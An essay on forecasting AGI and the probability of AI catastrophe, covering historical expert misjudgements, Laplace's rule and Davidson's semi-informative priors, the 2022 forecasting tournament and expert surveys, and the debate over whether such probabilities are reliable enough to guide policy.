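Szilard saw that if splitting uranium released neutrons, a bomb might be possible, and he wanted physicists to keep their results secret. He asked Rabi to tell Fermi, who was then at Columbia University. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi pressed him for a figure, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later said that both he and Fermi had wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing the possibility down and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. This account comes from Szilard's own recollections, recorded some twenty years later.

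Fermi's answer was a credence of 10%, not a verdict of impossibility. The later success of the chain reaction does not show that he was wrong, since one in ten of the things that deserve that credence should happen. He also took the possibility seriously enough to set up his own experiment. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for a neutron source, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons from fission in a single afternoon. Fermi's experiment soon confirmed the result.

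In August Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. The *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939) describes a chain reaction in the immediate future as almost certain, but a powerful new type of bomb only as "conceivable" and "much less certain". It adds that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. Six years later, aircraft dropped two such bombs on Japan, so even the people warning about the bomb had underestimated what was possible.

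Einstein's letter to Roosevelt probably mattered less than most accounts suggest. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that the committee Roosevelt set up had concluded by early 1941 that atomic bombs were feasible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. The push to build one came from Britain, where a committee known as MAUD had found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. Of all these mistaken verdicts, the American committee's most resembles a careful AI sceptic's view today. Its members accepted that the bomb was possible but misjudged the time and effort it would take.

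### Why famous mistakes mislead

People remember Rutherford's remark because events contradicted it so quickly. They have little reason to retell the many cases in which an expert called something impossible and no one ever did it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts call 1,000 things impossible and are right about 900 of them. If writers retell half of the 100 wrong verdicts but only 1% of the correct ones, readers will come across 50 wrong verdicts and 9 correct ones. They will think experts are wrong about 85% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

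In a review of long-range forecasting, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy observed that writers who think such forecasting is feasible list a few forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it is impossible list a few that failed badly.

Many expert verdicts of impossibility have held. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, or supposed ways to square the circle, trisect any angle or double the cube. It was right about all four, although physicists did not formulate the conservation of energy until the 1840s and mathematicians did not finish proving the three geometrical verdicts until 1882. The Academy had seen many bad proposals, and that experience was a good guide even without a proof.

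A bias in the other direction makes experts look more reliable than they are, because any list of verdicts that have held includes some that are wrong but have not yet been disproved.

### What separates the verdicts that held

The ban on travel faster than light is a strong verdict because it does not depend on the type of engine. By Einstein's special theory of relativity, an object of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has energy

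$$E = \frac{mc^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. As $v$ approaches $c$, the energy grows without limit, so no rocket, beam or undiscovered fuel can push the object up to light speed. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from Geneva to Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Most of their colleagues expected to find a mistake, and the following year the team traced the result mainly to a badly connected optical cable. Theorists still discuss ways around the limit, such as warping space itself, but these generally need exotic forms of energy that nobody knows how to produce.

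Rutherford's calculation, by contrast, showed only that beams of protons wasted nearly all their energy. It did not apply to neutrons, which the nucleus does not repel because they carry no charge. Such verdicts usually go wrong by concluding from one method's failure that every method will fail.

An expert verdict based on a well-tested law can still be wrong if it assumes that nothing relevant is missing. In 1862 Lord Kelvin used the conservation of energy to calculate that the Sun had almost certainly not shone for 500 million years. It is about 4.6 billion years old. The law was correct, but Kelvin had counted only the sources of heat known at the time, and he admitted that an unknown source would change the result. The missing source was nuclear fusion, as the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920.

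No law known in 2026 rules out superintelligence the way conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. Experts who judge it impossible point to the shortcomings of particular methods, or say that nobody can see how to build it. Such verdicts are good evidence about existing methods and the next few years. They are much weaker evidence about what people will ever do, though the Academy's record with geometry shows that they still have some value.

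### How accurate are technology forecasts?

Counting every forecast in a collection avoids the selection problem. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of them good and timely, with wide differences between fields. Well over half of the forecasts should have come true if the innovations were "very likely", so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident about progress.

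Military forecasters did better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and judged them quite accurate. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), by the same two researchers, put their accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. This may be partly because armed forces decide years ahead which technologies to pay for, which makes their future equipment easier to predict than most inventions.

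Neither result should carry much weight. Open Philanthropy found it difficult to learn much from old long-range forecasts, because many were too vague to score and few stated a degree of confidence. A score of 76% also means little unless we know how many of the forecasts were easy. And these collections consist of predictions that something would arrive, so they cannot show how often experts are right when they say something never will.

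AI's pioneers made the opposite mistake from Rutherford's. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. No machine beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, and in late 2026 the best AI agent still failed at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

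These forecasts are famous because they failed, so they are no fairer a sample than Rutherford's remark. They show how an early success can mislead the people closest to it. But the forecasters were wrong about dates. A sceptic who concluded in 1985 that machines would never beat the world chess champion would have made a worse mistake than Simon's, and would have been proved wrong in 1997.

### The 2022 tournament

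More recent forecasts come with probabilities, which makes them easier to judge. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an assessment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament.

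The results of three language model tests also surprised both groups: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group assigned to those results.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
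| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters sometimes expect too much of technology, and experts can be further off than generalists. On one climate question, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters about both AI and carbon capture, which brought them closer to the truth on AI and further from it on carbon capture. Over all 38 questions whose answers were known, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend.

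### An old forecast about the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the volunteers who maintain Lean certified it the next day. The hypothesis was one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and Williams notes that it was the second of them to be solved with AI within the year.

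The mathematician David Hilbert had made a forecast about this problem in a lecture around 1920, according to Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was in the audience. Hilbert hoped to see the Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. He thought the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody present would live to see a proof that $2^{\sqrt{2}}$ is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians settled the three problems in the reverse of the order he expected: the transcendence question by 1930, Fermat's theorem in the 1990s and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

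This too is a story people repeat because the expert was wrong. But Hilbert knew the field as well as anyone alive, and he could judge each problem's difficulty only by how hard it felt. Computer scientists who trusted the exponential time hypothesis were in much the same position.

### What a few results can show

An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone does not prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. (Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.) People also cite this question more than the other 37 because the result was so surprising. Williams compares the superforecasters' worst miss on these questions with one of the other side's most successful forecasts, a scenario of AI progress that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021,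 which has held up well.

Bayes' rule gives a fairer measure. On the Olympiad question, the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters', so the result favours the experts' view of AI progress by that factor. The four results in the table were not independent, since the same rapid improvement in language models probably drove all of them, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied together, which would give about 65. If the four results amount to little more than one observation, the combined factor is closer to 3 than to 65.

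Testing calibration on very unlikely events takes far more data. Suppose that events a forecaster gives a 2% chance actually happen 8% of the time, and that 50 independent questions of this kind have been settled. On average, four of the events will have happened, rather than the one expected at 2%. But there is still a 23% chance that two or fewer will have happened, which would seem consistent with the 2% forecasts.

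Even if one group were clearly more accurate on short-term questions, it might not be more reliable about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. If he has, the odds should move towards the experts' view by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, they should move the other way by a factor of only 1.09 (99% divided by 91%).

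## How can a probability be put on a breakthrough that has not been made?

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash by counting the crashes of similar drivers. AGI and superintelligence have never been built, so counting past cases would give them a probability of zero, as it would for anything that has not happened yet. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives a probability above zero even when every past attempt has failed. His rule gives a poor forecast for AGI, but the best-known attempt at a better one uses a revised version of it.

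### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how confident people should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if all they know about it is that it has risen every day so far. The AGI version of the question replaces days with years of research, and sunrises with years in which nobody built AGI. Suppose that every year has the same chance $p$ of success, but nobody knows what $p$ is. Laplace began by treating every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given $p$, the chance of $N$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^N$, and averaging over all values of $p$ gives

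$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

To find the chance that the next $m$ years also fail, divide the chance of $N+m$ failures in a row by the chance of $N$:

$$\frac{1/(N+m+1)}{1/(N+1)} = \frac{N+1}{N+m+1}$$

The chance of success in the next year is then $1/(N+2)$. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) offers an easy way to remember this formula, as the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

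AI became a field of research at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Tom Davidson, one of the co-authors of Chan and colleagues, applied Laplace's rule from that date in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. As Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, counted them, there had been 64 years of failure by 2020. The chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was therefore

$$1 - \frac{65}{81} \approx 20\%$$

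### Why 20% is too high

If every value of $p$ is equally likely, the average value is one half. The rule therefore implies a 50% chance that the Dartmouth researchers would have built AGI within a year, and a 91% chance that somebody would have done so within ten. Sixty-four failures lower the estimate a great deal, but the initial estimate was absurdly high.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended the rule in a discussion of Davidson's work. He pointed out that the Dartmouth group was very optimistic, since it proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in two months. Davidson answered in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021) that such optimism would have been a mistake whoever held it. He had listed some of the best examples of fast, dramatic technical progress, and even those took more than fifty years on average. The list also left out failed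 projects.

Laplace's rule has another defect, which is that its results depend on the unit of time. With a month as the unit, it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first month and 99% within ten years. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats it as ten trials and finds 52%. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After $T$ years without success, the chance of none in the next $t$ years is

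$$\frac{1}{1+t/T}$$

For AGI in 2020, this gives a 64/80 chance of no success by 2036, so the chance of success is still 20%. Sempere had noticed that the choice of time unit hardly matters once the record of failure is long. But Davidson observed that by the time it stops mattering, the rule has long implied that AGI should already exist. Sevilla and Erdil accept that their own formula is as over-optimistic as Laplace's about anything likely to take a long time.

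### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept Laplace's reasoning but turned its hidden assumptions into four numbers that a forecaster has to choose and defend. He called the results "semi-informative priors".

The most important choice is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first attempt succeeds, which Laplace's rule fixes at one half. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the estimate starts at 1 in 100, a hundred failures lower it to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. A forecaster must also decide what counts as a trial and choose a start date, because failures before serious work began are weak evidence.

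Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that had transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. He favoured a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year, and thought anything above 1 in 50 was hard to justify.

Take 1 in 300, with one virtual success. It is as if there had been 300 trials before 1956, of which 299 failed. The first real trial then fails with probability 299/300, the next with probability 300/301, and so on. Most of the terms cancel, so the chance of $n$ failures in a row is

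$$\frac{299}{300}\times\frac{300}{301}\times\cdots\times\frac{298+n}{299+n} = \frac{299}{299+n}$$

Success becomes more likely than not only after 299 years. The chance of 64 failures by 2020 is 299/363, or 82%, so on these assumptions nobody should be surprised that AGI had not arrived. By 2036 there will have been 80 trials, and the chance of AGI by then, given none by 2020, is

$$1 - \frac{299/379}{299/363} = 1 - \frac{363}{379} \approx 4\%$$

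Counting calendar years ignores how much work people do in each. Davidson tried two other definitions, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, or a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. A tenfold increase in computing power counts as about 231 trials, however long it takes. Because both quantities were growing quickly, his central estimates rose to 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power.

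Davidson's final forecast was a weighted average. He put 30% on each of the three definitions and 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted these weights for the failures so far. He acknowledged that he chose the initial weights by intuition. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% for 2036.

Sempere also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. He argued that AGI seems ambitious partly because people have tried and failed to build it for decades. A forecaster who starts with a low probability because AGI seems ambitious, then lowers it further because of the failures, counts those failures twice. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that hindsight might have influenced his range, in which case his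 estimates were too low.

### What has happened since

Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. He asked what that person should believe, because he wanted a starting point that others could adjust for evidence about AI itself.

By the end of 2026 this hermit would have heard of six more failed trials, one for each calendar year, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 in the worked example from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. Over the same six years, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 2021 Davidson warned that his near-term figures were too high because they ignored how far the AI systems of the day were from AGI. The figures still leave out the state of AI systems, which now makes them too low.

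How far a person should adjust their estimate depends on how surprising this progress would be if AGI were still decades away. Someone who starts at Davidson's 8% and thinks such progress is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't should move to about 47%. If they think it is three times as likely, they should move to about 21%. Neither ratio comes from data, so the estimate still depends on a guess, but people can now see that guess and dispute it.

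In January 2026 the philosopher Richard Chappell wrote that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. In a comment on Chappell (2026), *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a critic posting as fergusq replied that any given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing it, and that current methods are not leading to it. The critic recalled that in 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine could do. Nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another century.

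Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that follows extraordinary progress in AI than in one picked at random. Lovelace's contemporaries could have been 99% sure of a long delay and still have thought their own time more promising than most. He is right, and the critic granted part of this. But it doesn't follow that the probability for this decade is above 1%. The critic also still doubts whether language models are the right technology at all, and comparing decades can't settle that.

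### When failure suggests impossibility

Sceptics sometimes say that seventy years of failure show that AGI will never exist. Davidson's model can measure how strong that argument is. Suppose that a person in 1956 gave a 10% chance to AGI being impossible. (Since human brains already perform at the human level, "impossible" here is best read as "beyond what people will ever build".) If it is impossible, failure every year is certain. If it is possible, and the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, the chance of 64 failures is 299/363. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AGI is impossible rises to

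$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{299}{363}} \approx 12\%$$

Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures would be very surprising if AGI were possible, with a chance of only 1 in 65. The same 10% then rises to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{65}} \approx 88\%$$

The failure to build AGI so far is therefore strong evidence only against predictions of quick success, such as Herbert Simon's in 1958. It adds almost no support for the view of sceptics who always thought AGI extraordinarily difficult, because they already expected it.

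Davidson noticed that, once the 10% chance of impossibility is included, a more optimistic starting assumption can give a lower chance of AGI. Laplace's rule gives a 2.4% chance by 2036, while the much lower first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gives 3.7%. Early success is so likely under Laplace's rule that its absence is better explained by AGI being impossible.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

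Davidson's approach counts attempts and does not depend on how anyone will succeed, so it covers methods that nobody has yet imagined. Forecasters who want to use more of the evidence usually list the ways AGI might come about, such as larger language models or a detailed simulation of a brain, and estimate the chance of each. These lists cannot include methods that nobody has thought of. Similarly, Rutherford's calculation covered proton beams but not a neutron chain reaction, and Kelvin's sources of solar heat did not include nuclear fusion.

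The usual remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, a term the philosopher Abner Shimony used for the claim that the truth is something not on the list. A forecaster might give 80% to the listed possibilities and reserve 20% for the rest. Reserving some probability is better than reserving none, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. But it is hard to say how much to reserve.

Biologists can estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet caught. Alan Turing and his wartime assistant I. J. Good found that a good estimate is the share of observations so far that belong to kinds seen exactly once. If a naturalist catches a hundred butterflies and twenty of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next is a new species is about 20%. Someone could try this with the history of invention by counting how often a breakthrough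 came from a direction that experts had not listed. But the method assumes that observations are drawn more or less at random from a fixed population, which is a reasonable description of catching butterflies but not of inventing things.

Updating the probability of a catch-all hypothesis is even harder. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, but nobody can say how likely a five-year stall in AI progress would be if the truth about intelligence is something that nobody has thought of.

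When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, one proposal, which economists call reverse Bayesianism, is to give it some probability and keep the old possibilities in the same proportions to one another. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this is often wrong. Suppose you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. This new possibility should make an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, not just reduce the probability of both in proportion, because it explains the evidence that had made you suspicious.

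The same thing can happen with AI. If somebody thought of a simple reason why systems trained on human writing should level off near the human level, that idea would add a new forecast and also change the odds between existing ones. People can't calculate such a shift in advance, but Steele and Stefánsson hold that they can learn in what kinds of situation surprises are common. A forecaster of AI in 2100 should leave much more room for the unknown than astronomers working out the path of a known asteroid, who can leave very little. The people who trusted the exponential time hypothesis found out that such room is needed.

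A large catch-all could raise or lower the estimated risk from AI, because it includes unimagined obstacles and safeguards as well as unimagined dangers and ways of building superintelligence. Anyone who uses the unknown only to raise the risk is making a further assumption about what it contains.

### How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is?

Estimates of catastrophe need a further step, since superintelligence could arrive and do no great harm. A rough way to divide the problem is

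$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{superintelligence}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{superintelligence})$$

which leaves out harm from weaker systems. Davidson's kind of reasoning bears only on the first factor. For the second, forecasters have relied almost entirely on argument and judgement.

The most thorough attempt to collect such judgements is still the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts on various threats and 89 superforecasters spent June to October 2022 trying to persuade one another. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave catastrophe from any cause a 20% chance by 2100 and extinction a 6% chance, while the median superforecaster gave them 9% and 1%.

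Where AI was the cause, the gap was wider. These are the median probabilities that participants in the tournament gave to a catastrophe caused by AI:

| By the end of | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

The AI experts' figure was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but about six times for 2100, so the two groups disagreed partly about timing. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, so the experts differed more among themselves than the two medians did. All these forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released, and neither group has since proved clearly more accurate overall.

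Surveys reach more people than the tournament did but require much less of each participant. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, respondents estimated how good or bad the result would be if machines could outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. These estimates assume that such machines exist, have no date attached, and could cover outcomes short of extinction, so the figure is not directly comparable with the tournament's.

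Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Separate groups in the same survey answered different versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question was about future AI advances causing this outcome, and 10% when it was about people's inability to control advanced AI causing it. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

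Individual researchers also give figures. Scher and colleagues cite 20% from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio in 2023, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now asks similar questions regularly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and it also surveys superforecasters and the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's ninth round, participants gave separate estimates of the chance that a catastrophe from any source would kill more than 10% of people and the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's first report on the panel, the institute had to revise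 its account of one result because the question had asked people to predict what others would judge, not how likely the event was.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these figures. They say that past cases can't justify such a number to somebody who doubts it, because nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. AI also lacks a well-tested theory like the one for asteroids, where astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out from these how often large ones should occur. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although it paid them to persuade each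 other.

A good track record might still justify trusting a forecaster who could not explain the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could do this for rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet if the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better using the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and around a trillion using the Brier score, another common rule.

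These numbers are so large partly because rare events make up so little of the mixture. A test made up only of rare events would be far quicker. If the second forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of a thousand independent one-in-a-million events, the forecast would imply that about ten of them should happen, but almost certainly none would. If 1% were correct, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.004%. So people can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, but they can't show that someone who judges floods and plane crashes well will also judge superintelligence well. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument stands on that point.

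They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons the estimates might be too low only in a footnote, arguing that those who want to restrict people's freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible rule for governments but not a defensible way to estimate a risk, because a forecaster who corrects for errors in only one direction will end up with a biased number.

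Scher and colleagues at MIRI begin by noting that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to ban all large training runs worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a state should not impose such restrictions based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. They want policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and that help even if the risk is negligible.

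Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful to policymakers. Chappell makes a more general argument in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* (2024), though he was writing about charity and did not mention Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that people who decline to estimate something because it is too uncertain still have to decide what to do, and that a rough estimate is better than giving it no weight, which is what they usually do in practice.

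The charge does fit Narayanan and Kapoor when a safeguard costs money and is useful only if AI really does threaten a catastrophe. Such a safeguard can't be "helpful even if the risk is negligible", so it fails their test whether the true risk is 0.01% or 20%, just as it would if the risk were zero. A reader of their essay also argued that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would make matters worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor say it probably would.

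Chappell's critics also make good points. The blogger titotal had often found that a quantified analysis was only a gut feeling with a number attached. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replied that a gut feeling with a number is at least easier to criticise. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that a person can suspend judgement about the probability and decide on other grounds, and some decision rules do work without one. Chappell's own figures are no firmer than anyone else's. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he spreads his credence over several ways of estimating existential risk from all causes and arrives at between 0.1% and 5% this century, though he admits that these are "basically made-up numbers".

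Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the further difficulty that AI risk has no baseline. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to prevent it, and then ask how much a deflection mission would help. Forecasters can't separate the two for AI, because people create the danger, and companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecast of 3% therefore already includes a guess about how hard people will try to avoid the disaster. Two forecasters might agree completely about the technology and still give different figures because one has more faith in governments. If a figure is low because the forecaster expects people to take precautions, it doesn't justify skipping them.

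Governments can avoid part of the dispute by calculating how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify the cost of preventing it. Suppose a safety programme would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and officials value the loss at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. If the programme costs $10 billion, it is worth the money when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. The tournament's median forecasts for extinction alone were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both are above the threshold, so officials can go ahead without deciding whom to believe. If the programme costs $200 billion, the threshold rises to 2%, and only the AI experts' figure supports it. Officials would then need a reason to trust one group over the other, and the record so far does not provide one.

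## What if the argument for a very low probability is itself wrong?

An argument that superintelligence is extremely unlikely may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake can be far greater than the tiny probability the argument is meant to establish. This matters for some sceptics, who think the chance of superintelligence is so small that nobody needs to choose between forecasters. They usually rely on such an argument, for example one of the proposed impossibility proofs.

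### A formula for fallible arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the argument being sound. The chance that people actually want to know is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

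Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion piece of bad luck.

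The correction matters only when the original figure is extreme. Doubts of this size would barely change an estimate of 10%. They would lower an estimate of 99.9999999%, so people who think an AI catastrophe is practically certain also have to allow for their own mistakes. Ord and colleagues allow for errors in their own reasoning too. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

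The formula is meant for a probability that rests on a particular argument. A credence should already include a person's doubts about their own reasoning, so the formula gives no reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by AI unless they left those doubts out.

### How often are scientific arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail: the background theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the age of the Earth from its heat, because nobody then knew about radioactivity. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece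 of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate a rough error rate for scientific papers. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but one statistical model implied that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the error rate, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a study that attributed 62% of retractions to honest error. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* quotes a later analysis, from 2012, of 2,047 retracted papers. It attributed only 21% of the retractions to error and 67% to misconduct, so retractions are a poor measure of honest mistakes.

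Researchers can now look directly for mistakes in published papers. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on where they had appeared, had at least one that might be substantive. When people checked 316 of the flagged mistakes, 83% were real. GPT-5 found only 60% of the errors that the researchers planted as a test, so it probably missed many others. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports an automated search of more than 65,000 mathematics papers, with error rates from 3.6% to 13.6% depending on the field. Seven of the faulty papers were by Leonhard Euler, one of the greatest mathematicians.

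But a paper with a mistake can still reach a true conclusion. Bianchi and colleagues count a mistake as substantive even if it would only confuse a typical reader. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into a form that a computer can check. In seven of the papers, a missing assumption made the theorem false as stated, but most of the missing assumptions were trivial. Nobody has measured how often arguments about future technology fail beyond easy repair, which is the rate that matters here. This evidence is consistent with a rate anywhere from one in a thousand to one in ten.

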